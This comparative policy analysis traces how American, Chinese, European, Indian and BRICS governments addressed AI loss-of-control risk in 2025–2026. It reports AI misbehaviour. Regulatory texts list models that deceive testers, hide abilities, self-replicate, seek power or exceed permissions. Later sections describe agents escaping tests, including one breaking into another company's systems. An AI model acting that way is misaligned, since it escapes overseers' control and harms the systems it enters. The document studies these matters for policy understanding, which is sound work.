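In January 2025 the American government withdrew a Biden order that had named loss of control over AI as a danger. By the end of that year, Chinese standards writers had made preventing loss of control one of their principles, and the European Commission had endorsed a code under which companies test for it. Officials in all three places could read the same research on AI models, so differences in the available evidence explain little of the divergence.

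### Washington changes course

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, his first day back in office. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, he did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's decisions on many subjects. Companies no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs or share the results of their safety tests.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the only fault he mentioned in AI systems was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to write an action plan within 180 days. He told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed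 the new policy. Trump cited no test, study or incident, and the election is enough to explain the change.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy in Paris on 11 February, at the third of the summits that had begun at Bletchley. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Later in the speech, in a passage on video at Dailymotion, he said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) also quotes him as saying that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". Of the factors in the cost-benefit rule, he spoke mainly about the drawbacks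 of acting and hardly at all about the probability of harm.

At the end of the summit, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed a joint statement. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The United States and Britain did not sign. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British spokesperson who thought the statement was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. The Americans gave no reasons, but the Law Gazette inferred from Vance's speech that the two governments had refused for opposite reasons.

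The British complaint had some basis. The signatories listed AI access, jobs and energy use among their priorities. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but in their paragraph on safety they named only one specific danger, the risk to "information integrity". A government could refuse to sign because it took extreme risks seriously, so the list of signatories does not reliably show which governments feared which risks. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

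On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI. Lutnick told its staff to make voluntary agreements with developers and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told them to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other covert behaviour in the models of America's adversaries, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

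MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk towards speed and competition. The testing did continue, so the view MacKenzie reported is right about the work itself, but the word "demonstrable" supports Carvao's view. Testers can show today that a model helps to write malicious software, but nobody can point to a past catastrophe caused by loss of control. A rule that puts demonstrable risks first will therefore tend to leave loss of control until late, however probable it is.

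### What the AI Action Plan kept

The action plan appeared on 23 July. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents that began at Georgetown University, reproduces most of it in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The table compares how the plan and Biden's order treat the main risks.

| Risk | Biden's order, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Compulsory reports on models that could help non-experts | Kept, with voluntary testing by CAISI and screening of DNA orders |
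| Cyberattacks | Compulsory reports | Kept, with a new centre for sharing information about threats |
| Foreign models and users | Checks on foreign customers of American cloud services | Expanded, with tests of Chinese models for backdoors and censorship |
| Loss of control | Evasion of human oversight, in a definition | Recast as a research problem |
| Bias | Discrimination against groups of people | Recast as "top-down ideological bias" |
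| Disinformation | Listed among the dangers | Dropped, apart from fake evidence in court |
| Jobs | Harm to workers | Recast as a need for retraining and better data |

Trump's advisers were firmest on biosecurity. They proposed that every institution with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check who their customers are. They wanted the government to enforce this rather than take the institutions' word for it.

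They also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The guide does not specifically mention misinformation, according to CSET, so that part of the instruction looks like a message to supporters.

On loss of control, the advisers wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, so its behaviour is hard to predict. They presented this as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. They proposed a research programme, under the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. A government that feared losing control of AI would pay for much the same research, so the change of wording may have affected laboratories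 less than regulators.

In September, California passed a law on frontier models that defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. In his December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump accused Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry" and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so loss of control stayed in American legislation, but only at state level.

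### China's Framework 2.0

In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Technical bodies again supplied the details, publishing the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September.

China's computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of the upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and TC260 issued it as a technical document (official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgements include leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. The framework therefore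 reflects what the regulator and a large part of the industry could agree to publish.

Framework 1.0 put uncontrollable AI last among 26 risks. Framework 2.0 added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, according to Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted in China Daily. Wang called the change a "major leap" and wrote that the framework protects humanity's long-term survival, along with national security and social stability. His commentary appeared on the Cyberspace Administration's website, so the regulator was at least content with this reading.

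In an appendix on trustworthy AI, the drafters put human control first. They said developers should build systems so that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", they recommended circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and one-click controls that let an operator stop it. These measures share the weakness of the stop button in the EU's 2021 proposal. Geopolitechs also lists ways to restore an earlier version of a model and to log what it does, which would help operators notice trouble sooner.

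The drafters warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase refers to misuse, in which people get hold of dangerous knowledge, but in translation it misleadingly suggests a system escaping its operators. Anyone who counts uses of "loss of control" in Chinese texts without separating these meanings will overstate Beijing's concern about systems escaping.

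The drafters noted that extremists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents and uses them in its answer. They kept Framework 1.0's advice to exclude sensitive material from the training data. Excluding it from training doesn't stop a model from finding it later, so developers would also have to restrict what the model can look up.

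Sheehan and Singer call the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. A flaw in a popular model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The framework recommends only that developers assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so there may be no good remedy after release.

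The drafters also wrote more about jobs and about students who rely too heavily on AI. They introduced a way to grade risks by how capable a system is, what it does and how many people use it. Ten days later, TC260 began recruiting authors for a formal standard on grading. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* treats the grading and the finer classification of risks as the main changes.

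China's binding AI rules still dealt mainly with content. Sheehan and Singer judge that control of politically sensitive material has driven these rules and will continue to do so. Rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 require companies to label content made by AI. In October the national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article calls for better monitoring of risks but sets out no duties for a developer whose model might escape. In late 2025 a company could still ignore the advice on circuit breakers without breaking a rule.

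Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework was mainly for a domestic audience, although the drafters published an English translation and China Daily quotes Professor Hong Yanqing, of the Beijing Institute of Technology, on how it aligns China with international norms. The regulator released it at China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had led to domestic standards within months. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the passages on control are better evidence of belief than Xi's 2023 initiative was, since drafters gain little by posturing to their own standards bodies.

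China's main AI policy document for foreign readers that year was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the government released in Shanghai on 26 July, three days after the American plan. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. That point calls for risk assessments, testing and sharing information about threats. Most of the others concern infrastructure, data, open cooperation and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

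At the Paris summit in February, Chinese institutions had presented their counterpart to the American and British institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, rather than a government agency with its own testing staff. Geopolitechs expected Li's new organisation to take over the association's international role soon. Foreign testers who wanted a Chinese partner therefore had several bodies they could approach, and it was not obvious which to choose.

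### Europe asks companies for estimates

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks but doesn't explain how. Independent experts wrote guidance, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 and endorsed in August. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

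Every signatory with a model that poses systemic risk must assess four dangers:

1. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Loss of control.
3. Help with cyberattacks.
4. Harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe and do.

The drafters defined loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They listed possible causes, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed. A company must examine both what its model can do and what it tends to do. Tendencies are harder to test, because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

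The company must then describe how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before going ahead, or hold back or withdraw the model. It must also report serious incidents. If a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the company's systems, the first report is due within five days. The Code also asks companies to estimate the probability of loss of control, which no government had published. They may express it in words or as a score.

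The four categories soon appeared in companies' documents. METR (2025), an American research group that tests frontier models, reproduces a developer's framework that uses exactly these four. Companies can easily match the wording in such documents, so a match is weak evidence of how carefully anyone does the assessment.

In November the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, after companies had lobbied for more time. It did not propose changing the timetable for the rules on systemic risks. Under the proposal, the rules that lawmakers had written first, to deal with ethical harms, would take effect after the systemic-risk rules they had added late.

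### BRICS and India

The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July. It is mostly about who makes the rules and who benefits from AI. The leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global system, and they defended each country's right to develop AI and regulate it at home. They asked for fair access to technology, support for open-source AI, and payment for people whose work companies use as training data. Their concerns included bias, false information and harm to workers. Because China and Russia belong to the group, the statement does not represent only the Global South.

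India signed it and then took a different approach at home. Its IT ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November, with "Innovation over Restraint" as one of seven principles. The guidelines' list of risks includes malicious use such as deepfakes, biased decisions, lack of transparency, dependence on a few suppliers, threats to national security and loss of control. The ministry saw no need for a separate AI law for now and proposed relying on existing laws, along with a coordinating group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute.

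Both texts discuss access and ethical harms at length. But the BRICS leaders attributed the problem largely to the distribution of power between countries, while Indian officials wrote about deepfakes and discrimination that Indian courts and regulators could act on. India's text also lists loss of control as a risk, which its 2018 strategy did not.

The Indian officials also wanted a national risk assessment system based on "empirical evidence of harm". Like Lutnick's "demonstrable risks", that standard gives more weight to frequent harms such as deepfakes than to loss of control, unless officials also accept test results as evidence.

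### How much Washington and Beijing had in common before the turn

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide a baseline in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and read them in the original languages. They labeled 430 passages by risk and by method of governance, using categories adapted from AGORA. Two of them then independently graded the overlap in each category and settled differences by discussion.

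| Overlap | Criterion | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Most or all of the material agrees | Limited transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Some agreement, with key differences | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplained outputs, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, registration, watermarks |
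| Weak | Most of the material differs in understanding or emphasis | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on data or computing, pilot schemes |

Siddiqui and colleagues grade the overlap on "dangerous capabilities" as moderate, but it varies widely among the dangers in that category. They describe the overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as quite strong. They found much less Chinese concern about mass persuasion by AI. They found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but American documents discussed these risks far more. They also noted that a Chinese research institute's approach to testing classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the internet, so two laboratories could test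 the same model for "chemical risk" and measure different things.

The grades depend a good deal on which documents were sampled. Nine documents from the American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that Biden's order features heavily. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, so nearly half of the Chinese evidence is not official. The team published no statistic for how often its coders agreed. Because it was looking for topics on which the two countries could talk, it discussed only the areas of strong and moderate overlap in detail and did not explain why privacy is a weak area.

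Overlap in this study also means that two sides understand a risk in a similar way. It doesn't show whether they think the risk is likely or important. This helps reconcile the findings with those of Guo and Zhang, who saw incompatible systems in many of the same countries' texts, because two governments can define "reliability" the same way and still use it for different purposes.

Biden's order has been revoked, and the Chinese documents predate both versions of the framework. Repeating the comparison with texts from 2025 would probably show at least as much overlap on weapons and less on bias. American federal documents discussed loss of control more than Chinese ones did in 2024, but by late 2025 China's Framework 2.0 discussed it more fully.

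### Do governments protect what their own firms sell?

One explanation for these differences is that governments play down the risks of their own companies' products. The American plan fits this explanation well. CSET found that Trump's advisers adopted many of the recommendations from prominent respondents, and that companies had complained about differing state laws. CAISI is industry's main contact in government, and it looks for covert behaviour specifically in adversaries' models. In September it published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The EU, which had few frontier developers to protect, asked the most of such companies.

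The timing counts against this explanation, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also selling frontier models under Biden, when the federal government demanded reports from them. Commercial interests that existed under both administrations cannot by themselves explain why the policy reversed in January 2025, although the new administration may have given them more weight. Companies also did not get everything they wanted. Google and others had stressed that immigration was important for attracting skilled researchers, but the plan left it out.

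Trump's advisers also acknowledged in the plan that the risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. They expected the most dangerous capabilities to appear in American products first.

China is the best counterexample. By September 2025 its companies were among the world's leading developers of open-weight models, and Alibaba, one of the largest, helped with Framework 2.0. Framework 2.0 still warned that such models make crime easier. The warning is informative because a government that only wanted to promote its developers would be less likely to publish it than one that was worried about open-weight models. Suppose the probabilities are 10% for the first government and 60% for the second. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and a reader who began with even odds should put the chance of real worry at about 86%. The true ratio may be lower,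 since the drafters may simply have wanted a complete list of risks. Chen Yixin's warning about American models a year later has a ratio close to 1, because it also helped to promote Chinese models and so either government would have been about equally likely to issue it.

Commercial interest better explains how much governments ask of companies. The US and Chinese governments both named serious risks in their own companies' products, then proposed voluntary tests or non-binding advice. India did much the same. It had few frontier developers, but its large software industry wanted to use AI cheaply.

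### Do governments stress risks that justify their powers?

A second explanation is that officials emphasize dangers that call for powers they already want. The Chinese Communist Party controlled information long before generative AI existed, and its strictest AI rules govern content. Trump's advisers wanted tighter controls on chip exports and wrote at length about adversaries' use of AI. They also wanted federal buyers to reject models with a political slant, which gives the government influence over models' output. The BRICS leaders, who wanted a larger role for the UN, described a problem the UN would be well placed to handle.

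This explanation can be made to fit almost any case, because almost any danger could justify some power. A fair test requires evidence that the government wanted the power before it named the danger. That evidence exists for Chinese censorship and for American chip controls, which began in 2022. But it doesn't prove that officials exaggerated the danger, because a government that sincerely feared Chinese military AI would also want to restrict chips.

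Some governments gave up, sought to delay or advised against new legal powers over risks that they continued to stress. Trump's advisers ranked weapons and cyberattacks among their top concerns, but Trump had cancelled the compulsory reports from which officials would have learned which models to worry about. CAISI depended on companies' consent. The European Commission, which had spent years acquiring authority over high-risk AI, asked lawmakers to postpone part of it. Indian officials described a long list of harms but recommended against a new law.

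The Chinese passages on loss of control don't fit this explanation well either. Providers whose services could influence public opinion already had to register their algorithms and submit security assessments to the Cyberspace Administration, and a non-binding text about circuit breakers gave the regulator no further authority. The text could have been preparation for binding rules, since TC260's guidance often becomes a standard. But officials who only wanted a reason to supervise AI companies more closely didn't need to bring up the survival of humanity, because concerns about political content had given them one for years.

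## 2026: loss of control reaches the highest-level texts

At the end of 2025, the most detailed Chinese passages on loss of control were in voluntary guidance from TC260. In July 2026 Xi Jinping raised the subject, and in November the Communist Party's theory journal printed a warning about human survival. President Trump spent much of the year dismissing such fears, but he also signed an order that treats advanced models as a security problem, and by November he was discussing guardrails with Xi.

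### Four Chinese texts in seven months

In May, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines asked developers to get better at detecting misbehavior by agents, intervening, stopping them and repairing the damage, according to The Straits Times. Users were to have the final say over any decision an agent makes on its own. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities, which are everyday security problems. This suggests that the regulators mostly had in mind errors that a person could stop once they noticed them, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or making the wrong payment.

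At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superintelligence, and it picked the passages that support its case. Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") lists the speech's four points in order: openness and innovation, safety, respect between civilisations, and better global governance.

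Xi also asked the authorities to watch both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI. Intrinsic risks come from flaws in the technology, and derivative risks come from its effects on society. Both categories are from the frameworks of TC260, the standards committee, and the terms probably reached Xi from there.

Xi's call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control soon reappeared in lower-level texts. In September TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which it had prepared under the internet regulator's guidance. One of the framework's five principles repeats the call. Qing Yuan's essay, which the theory journal *Qiushi* published on 16 November, contains the same Chinese sentence as the framework, character for character.

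The speech, the framework and the essay therefore provide less evidence than three independent texts would. Suppose each text, taken alone, is twice as likely to appear if China's leaders are seriously worried as if they are not. Three independent texts would have a combined likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which turns even odds into a probability of about 89%. If the framework and the essay only copy the speech, the ratio stays near 2 and the probability near 67%. The later texts are more informative where they add to Xi's words than where they repeat them.

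### What Framework 3.0 adds

Framework 2.0 said that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence and then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The preface to Framework 3.0 describes part of this as already happening. It says that AI shows a tendency to accelerate itself, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves, and that whether people can still foresee and control the speed and direction of this process calls for attention and vigilance.

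Self-acceleration is a problem for regulators because they need time to agree on rules. Ten generations of models take ten years to build at one year each, but only about four and a half if the first takes a year and each generation helps developers build the next in a fifth less time. Qing Yuan notes that negotiating a single global standard often takes several years, so negotiators could finish a rule for models that nobody uses any more.

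Agents get their own category of risk in Framework 3.0, and a nine-page appendix on how to manage them. The drafters describe four weak points:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than its task requires.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands an instruction, or an attacker replaces its goal.
- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with the programs and services that the agent calls on.
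- **Memory.** The agent stores false information, or leaks what it has stored.

Most of these are cases of a fault or an outsider corrupting an agent. The drafters cover models that misbehave by themselves under the intrinsic flaws of models, where they warn that a model may break rules to complete a task, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. They support this with a box of reported incidents. In 2024 TC260 put uncontrollable AI at the end of its list, under ethics. The early signs of uncontrollable AI now appear near the front, a few lines below hallucination, as defects that engineers should look for.

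The chapter on cyberattacks describes a related danger, in which an agent with a legitimate task oversteps its rules, forms its own plan of attack and breaks into other systems. The May guidelines were based on the assumption that operators would notice a misbehaving agent. A model that hides its abilities from testers undermines that assumption, so the risks in the two lists need different remedies.

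TC260 still calls promoting innovation the "first priority", but in the same sentence it makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal, so officials can emphasise either. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials in which the authorities tolerate mistakes. It also calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and for prompt action against anything that endangers human survival, but its framework does not oblige any company to stop a training run.

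The drafters also kept a complaint from the first version, which lists among the intrinsic risks that "certain countries" use export controls and technological monopolies to cut others off from chips, software and services. American officials defend chip controls as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from a rival. Under the cost-benefit rule, Washington counts the controls as a way to reduce risk and Beijing counts them as a risk, and no test of an AI model could resolve that disagreement.

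### Two readings of the *Qiushi* essay

In the one sentence that drew attention abroad, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. The sentence comes near the end of a paragraph about cross-border risks, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

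There are good reasons to read it as a policy signal. The Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, and the essay follows Xi's July speech closely. TC260 had voiced a similar worry about self-improving AI two months earlier. An editor who believed the leadership regarded extinction as science fiction would have had reason to cut the sentence. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so it may also have been meant for American readers.

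There are about equally good reasons to read the essay as one writer's view in one journal. Qing Yuan's byline lists no official position, and most of the essay deals with unequal access to AI, slow negotiations and export controls. Qing Yuan suggests that governments first work together on climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and everyday services, because these are less sensitive. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion soon would probably not start there. The newsletter AI Safety in China also describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of general AI, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

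On either reading, the essay does not call for slowing down. Qing Yuan wants to leave industry room to experiment and hopes innovation and risk control can advance together. The state-run *Global Times* had attacked Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. A government can sincerely fear loss of control and still suspect that a rival's call for a pause is a trick, particularly if it thinks it is behind in AI.

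Qing Yuan also argues that governments disagree because Americans and Europeans start from the rights of the individual, while developing countries balance the individual against the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. In this view, they therefore draw their red lines in different places on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and data. The argument is convenient for Beijing because it makes criticism of Chinese surveillance look like a cultural difference. It is also partly right, at least about ethical harms.

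### Trump's June order and the model nobody instructed

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, is mainly about protecting computers. It gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies only have to consult NIST, which oversees CAISI.

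Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He told Homeland Security to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. Everything he asked of AI developers is voluntary. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

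The order has no provision for a model that breaks into a system without instructions. Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to enter a computer illegally, and the main American hacking law applies to people who do so intentionally. A month later, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The NSA's classified tests could still help with such cases, because a model's skill at hacking determines how much damage it could do, whether or not a person is directing it. But the tests would not show how often a model goes beyond its instructions.

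### A new name for an old definition

In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use that term in letters, press statements, websites and reports. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term.

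Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, such as a spam filter. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for a machine that outthinks the best human minds in nearly every field, so an American official who wants to warn about such a machine no longer has a separate word for it.

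Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Only Congress can change the statute, and until it does, agencies must use the president's term while applying laws that use the old one. Trump called people who refuse the new term "THE ENEMY!", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

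On the same day, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

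The accord may not be very demanding, since Meta signed it after refusing in 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice, which is also voluntary but asks for risk estimates. Meta may have signed in Washington because the terms were lighter, or because refusing the president in person would have done the company more harm than refusing the EU.

By autumn, parts of the American government disagreed about how to treat the danger. Trump compared fears about AI to "hoaxes", but on his orders his security agencies were building secret tests for models that they considered potentially dangerous. Members of Congress from both parties had criticised his response to the escaped agents as too weak. Of the three, Trump's remarks are the least useful evidence of what the government believes, because a government convinced that the whole subject was a hoax would have no reason to spend money and effort on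 the tests.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI guardrails in September, while Trump publicly rejected them. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls these talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had held one in Geneva in May 2024. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September and Trump resisted curbs.

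Two days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel requires little of either government and could prevent a serious mistake. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and entered an American power company's network, officials in Washington would need to learn quickly that nobody in Beijing had ordered an attack. A government could want that channel even if it thought an escape very unlikely.

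The two governments described the meeting differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American term and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Qing Yuan, writing two months later, still used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

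Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, but they did not discuss a definition. After his September order, it is hard to tell whether he meant machines that surpass people or AI in general. The guardrails place no duty on any developer until they are written down.

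AI was also one of many topics at the meeting, along with tariff cuts on roughly $60 billion of trade, American farm exports and an expiring trade truce. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the leaders met. Either leader could have made conciliatory statements about AI in return for something else, and Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" afterwards may have been part of such an exchange.

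The most specific result concerns weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should take part in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In November 2024, Xi and Biden had agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described extends to other weapons, but "involve" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer switches on a system in the morning and lets it choose targets all day.

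### Europe enforces one set of rules and postpones another

On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules cover the assessment of systemic risks, including loss of control.

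European lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on the same day. Rules for AI in areas such as recruitment and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Job applicants turned down by a biased recruitment program will therefore wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Thousands of ordinary businesses would have had to comply with the high-risk rules and asked for more time, whereas the rules on systemic risk apply to only a handful of developers, so the delay does not show that Europeans care less about bias.

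Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, over agents that had escaped from tests. The cases could depend on one article of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A developer can argue that it was running a closed laboratory test, to which the Commission can answer that the test stopped being closed when the agent reached another company's computers.

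If the developers' interpretation prevails, Europe's binding rules on loss of control will apply only once a company releases a model. The escapes that prompted the investigations happened during testing, so lawmakers would have to amend the Act to cover similar ones.

### New Delhi, the UN and a Chinese-led organisation

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth of the summits that began at Bletchley. More than 80 countries endorsed the non-binding New Delhi declaration, including China and the United States; the United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. The declaration has seven themes: access to AI resources, skills, social inclusion, science, efficient systems, economic growth, and secure and trusted AI. Loss of control is not one of them. The declaration won support from many more countries than the 28 that had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, but it covered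 subjects that were easier to agree on.

The UN General Assembly had created two bodies in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state, and diplomats planned its first session for July 2026 in Geneva. A scientific panel of 40 experts provides the Dialogue with assessments of existing research. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against it. Neither body deals with military AI. For countries such as Kenya and Rwanda, which have no laboratory able to test a frontier model, the panel offers a source of evidence that neither superpower controls. Its findings may carry less weight in Washington, which opposed the panel from the start.

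China set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in 2026, after Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025. Qing Yuan's essay presents it as China's response to the wishes of the Global South, and cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The essay recommends helping developing countries with computing power, training and simple applications.

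TC260 wants the same organisation to help align countries' strategies, rules and technical standards. A government that joins for the computing power could therefore end up adopting Chinese standards too, including those on loss of control. This would spread the terms China uses for AI risks, but it would not show whether the new members also fear loss of control.

### What African governments write about AI

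In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined African positions in more detail. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read national strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries (12 according to their introduction) and the African Union. They decided the documents were too few, and too varied in type, length and language, to sort by topic with software, so they read each one in full and graded its tone, its emphasis on development and its attention to safety.

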